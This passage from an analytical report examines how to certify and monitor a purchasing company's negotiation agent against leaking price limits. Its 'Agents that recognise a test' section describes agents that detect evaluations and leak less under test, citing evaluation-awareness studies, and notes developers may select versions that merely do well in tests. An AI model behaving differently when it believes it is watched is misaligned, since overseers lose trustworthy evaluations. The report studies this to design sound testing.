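This is difficult to achieve with a language-model agent, whose loss lacks the curvature that the theorem requires. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that retraining has also reached stable points with neural networks, and describes variants that slow the retraining to avoid large jumps. However, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the theory assumes smooth responses and does not model what the responding parties want. A seller who wants the price limit may ignore a hundred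 small changes to the agent and then exploit the next one. Sample size is also an obstacle. Under Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee, halving the permitted distance from the stable point doubles the required sample for each dimension of the data, so ten dimensions require a sample about 1,000 times as large.

#### Buyers who adapt to their own agent

The company's own staff may also change how they use the agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies people who describe what they want to an automated proxy that then acts for them. The most a person can gain by misdescribing their wishes is the difference between the result of the best possible description and the result of an honest one. Honesty is the best policy only if an honest description already leads the proxy to the best action that any description could.

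Safety limits can break this condition. Dube had 25 language models bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and reduced the part of every bid above 40 by 60%. For a client who valued the item at 200, the best bid was 100, but the limit reduced it to 64. Reporting a value of 375 produced a final bid of about 99. Overstating the value benefited the client with all 25 models, by an average factor of 1.2 to 1.8 depending on the model. Dube proves that if such a limit moves the honest bid away from the best one but keeps the best bid available, honesty is not optimal.

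If the purchasing company caps its agent's offers after the test, buyers may start to overstate their price limits. The test measured leaks of these limits when buyers stated them honestly. If buyers overstate them, a leak would disclose a higher figure, and the agent's more generous offers might change how sellers behave.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even if the sellers don't change, the requirement that v(c) be the same in the test and in use can also fail if the agent can tell test sellers from real ones and treats them differently.

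Suppose the agent handles a share p of test negotiations, and a share q of real ones, in the way it handles tests. Its leak rate is t in those negotiations and u in all others. The deployment rate exceeds the measured rate by:

(p − q) × (u − t)

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests as tests but also mistakes 20% of real negotiations for tests. If it leaks in 1% of the negotiations it believes are tests and 9% of those it believes are real, its leak rate is 2.6% in testing and 7.4% in deployment. The two rates would be equal if the agent could not tell tests from real negotiations, or if it behaved the same way in both.

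*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

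Some of this may be recognition of writing style. When six models each judged real transcripts that all six had produced, which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A purchasing agent could have similar clues. Simulated customers on τ-bench wrote far fewer very short messages than people did, so an agent might learn to associate complete sentences with a test.

If a model's scores use all the available information, p − q cannot exceed 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.52 for the lowest AUROC and 0.78 for the highest. A company could calculate this limit for its own test by having the agent's model classify transcripts from test and real sellers. With an AUROC of 0.55, recognition could account for at most a tenth of the difference between u and t. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that cannot recognise a test when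 asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. But they assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

These results measure p and q, not u − t. Some evidence suggests that u and t can differ. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activations. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. None of this evidence gives a value of u − t for a negotiating agent.

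Greater capability could make the problem worse, because a test must reproduce more details of an agent's situation if the agent responds to more of them. The problem can also arise without any planning by the agent, because its developer knows that customers will test it and may select versions that do well in tests.

An evaluation that the developer expects can still be useful if it changes the developer's incentives. Suppose a vendor saves €1 per negotiation by supplying a company with a cheaper model, but loses a €1,000 contract if a hidden check reveals this. If the vendor can't recognise the checks, checking one in every 1,000 negotiations is enough to remove the incentive. If it recognises 80% of them and supplies the better model each time, the company needs to check about one in 200. The company also has to commit to the checks, for example by paying for them in advance. Otherwise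 it will be tempted to skip them to save money once it trusts the vendor, and a vendor who expects this has no reason to supply the better model. Because the checks influence the vendor, a clean result does not show what the vendor would do without them.

### Updates and re-certification

A new version of the agent can change v(c) for every seller, while new sellers or new seller software can change D, v(c) or both. Testing every version from scratch would be expensive if the agent changes weekly. Dube proposes a rule that ties the number of tests to the size of the changes.

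Dube's certificate limits how much any user can gain by misdescribing their wishes, and it identifies the version of the proxies by a hash, a short code computed from their files. Suppose that there are n proxies, that moving one proxy's action by a distance d changes anyone's payoff by at most L × d, and that an update moves no proxy's action by more than Δ for any possible instruction. The highest possible gain then rises by at most:

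2 × L × n × Δ

The factor of 2 appears because the gain is the difference between two payoffs, the best available one and the honest one. Each can change by L × n × Δ, in opposite directions.

The rule works as follows:

1. Estimate the gain from N samples and publish the estimate plus a safety margin s.
2. After each update, add its drift bound, 2LnΔ, to a running total called the accumulator.
3. If the next update would take the accumulator above s, test the new version on N fresh samples before releasing it.
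4. Publish the new estimate plus s, and reset the accumulator to zero.

The published limit therefore also holds between tests. If B is the sum of Δ over all updates, the number of certificates K is at most 2LnB/s, rounded up, plus 1. Each certificate fails with probability at most δ, so by the union bound they all hold with probability at least 1 − Kδ.

The same rule could govern the purchasing agent's leak rate. If each weekly update can raise the rate by at most 0.3 points and s is 2 points, the seventh update triggers a test. The company needs at most nine certificates over 52 updates. Nine certificates at 95% confidence each would guarantee only 55% confidence for the whole year, so they have to share a total failure probability of 5%. A company that doesn't know how many renewals it will need can give the jth certificate a failure probability of 5%/(j(j + 1)), which keeps the total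 within 5% for any number of renewals. Hoeffding's margin for the ninth certificate is then about 58% wider than for a single certificate at 95% confidence.

The accumulator can overestimate drift because it counts every change, even one that a later update reverses. A company that keeps the certified version can instead compare it directly with the current version, since the drift bound applies to any two versions.

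#### Whether anyone can observe the drift

The rule requires an upper limit on Δ over every possible instruction. This limit is easy to calculate for a bidding program that multiplies the client's value by a fixed number. If values are at most 300 and the multiplier changes from 0.90 to 0.92, no bid moves by more than 6.

A language model has no such formula. Comparing two versions on 1,000 conversations shows how much they differ in those conversations, but not how much they differ in cases the sample lacks, such as a seller claiming to be an auditor. The limit on how much they can differ is also very strict. If the agent sends at most 20 messages, and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the two versions' probabilities for the next message, the leak rate can change by up to 20Δ. A margin of 2 percentage points would therefore limit Δ to 0.001, which even a minor rewording of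 the instructions could exceed.

To limit the change in the mean leak rate, the company can use the average distance between the two versions' next-message probabilities instead of the maximum. For each message of a negotiation, it averages this distance over the conversations that the old version has in use. The mean leak rate can change by at most the sum of these averages. The company can estimate the sum from a random sample of recorded negotiations if it has access to the probabilities. This limit applies only while sellers behave as they did in the records, and testing the new version on fresh sellers may take no more work.

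If another company supplies the model, the buyer may not know that it has changed, and a hash of the buyer's own instructions and tools would not reveal the change. Dube notes that a silent update by a provider is an uncertified change, and he called most of the models in his own experiment by names that the provider could redirect to another version. Asking for a dated version and a notice period before changes is therefore more useful than a drift formula that nobody can apply.

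Dube's rule covers changes in the proxies but assumes a fixed population. The purchasing company could add a second term for D. If probing sellers rise from 30% to 36% of negotiations and easygoing ones fall by the same amount, the leak rate increases by 6% × 14 points (the difference in leak rate between the two groups), or about 0.8 points. The company would have no figure to add for sellers who change their software without saying so.

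### What monitoring can repair

Monitoring is most useful when the company can see a change before it causes a leak.

| Change | Visible without a leak to a real seller | Visible only through leaks to real sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Probing sellers seek out the agent | Their share of conversations | A rise in the share of skilled negotiators among them |
| Sellers learn a new tactic | An unusual question spreading among sellers | Whether the tactic works |
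| The agent recognises tests | How easily a model separates test and real transcripts | The leak rate with real sellers |
| The agent changes | A new version number, or different results with hidden test sellers | Weaknesses that the test sellers do not provoke |

The company can correct for a change in the mix of sellers by reweighting its existing results, without waiting for more leaks. To find out whether the agent caused the change, it can compare the sellers the agent meets with those in a market where people still do the buying. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect when a system has caused this kind of change in a stream of data.

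The company can sometimes assess a change in the agent from its files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) scores edits to *skill files*, which tell an agent how to perform particular tasks. The method converts the old and new text into vectors and learns which direction of change corresponds to a trait, here seeking sensitive data. On 68 pairs of files, it correctly identified whether an edit increased or reduced the trait in 91.2% of cases, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules. A leading language model was right every time when simply asked the question, although the vector method has the advantage of always giving identical files the same score.

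The edits were artificial and meant to be clear, so routine ones would be harder to judge. If 10 of every 1,000 edits were harmful and the method misclassified 8.8% of both harmful and harmless edits, it would flag about nine harmful edits and 87 harmless ones. Leshin and colleagues also describe how a trusted server can score one organisation's files for another organisation that never sees them. This could make a seller's agent less opaque, but it does not protect against a seller who hides files or substitutes false ones, or detect a change in the underlying model.

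When v(c) rises because sellers have found a new trick, the company usually can't detect the change until the agent has leaked. Suppose the leak rate goes from 5.8% to 10%. To detect this with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it, the company needs results from about 440 negotiations with different sellers. By then the agent will have leaked about 44 times, 18 more than at the old rate. Checking continuously requires a confidence sequence or a similar correction. If a trick always works but only 1% of sellers use it, it will take an average of 100 negotiations for the company to see it, and it will see it only because the agent leaked.

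Relying on monitoring may be acceptable for a certificate on the mean, because the company can withdraw the agent before the extra losses become large. If one leak would be ruinous, monitoring would detect the problem too late. Releasing each new version to a small share of negotiations first limits the damage from an update. If the new version leaks 10% of the time, a trial of 100 negotiations would cause about 10 leaks, compared with about 1,000 over a year of 10,000 negotiations. Hidden test sellers can reveal some weaknesses without leaking anything to real sellers, but they can only try tactics that the company already knows.
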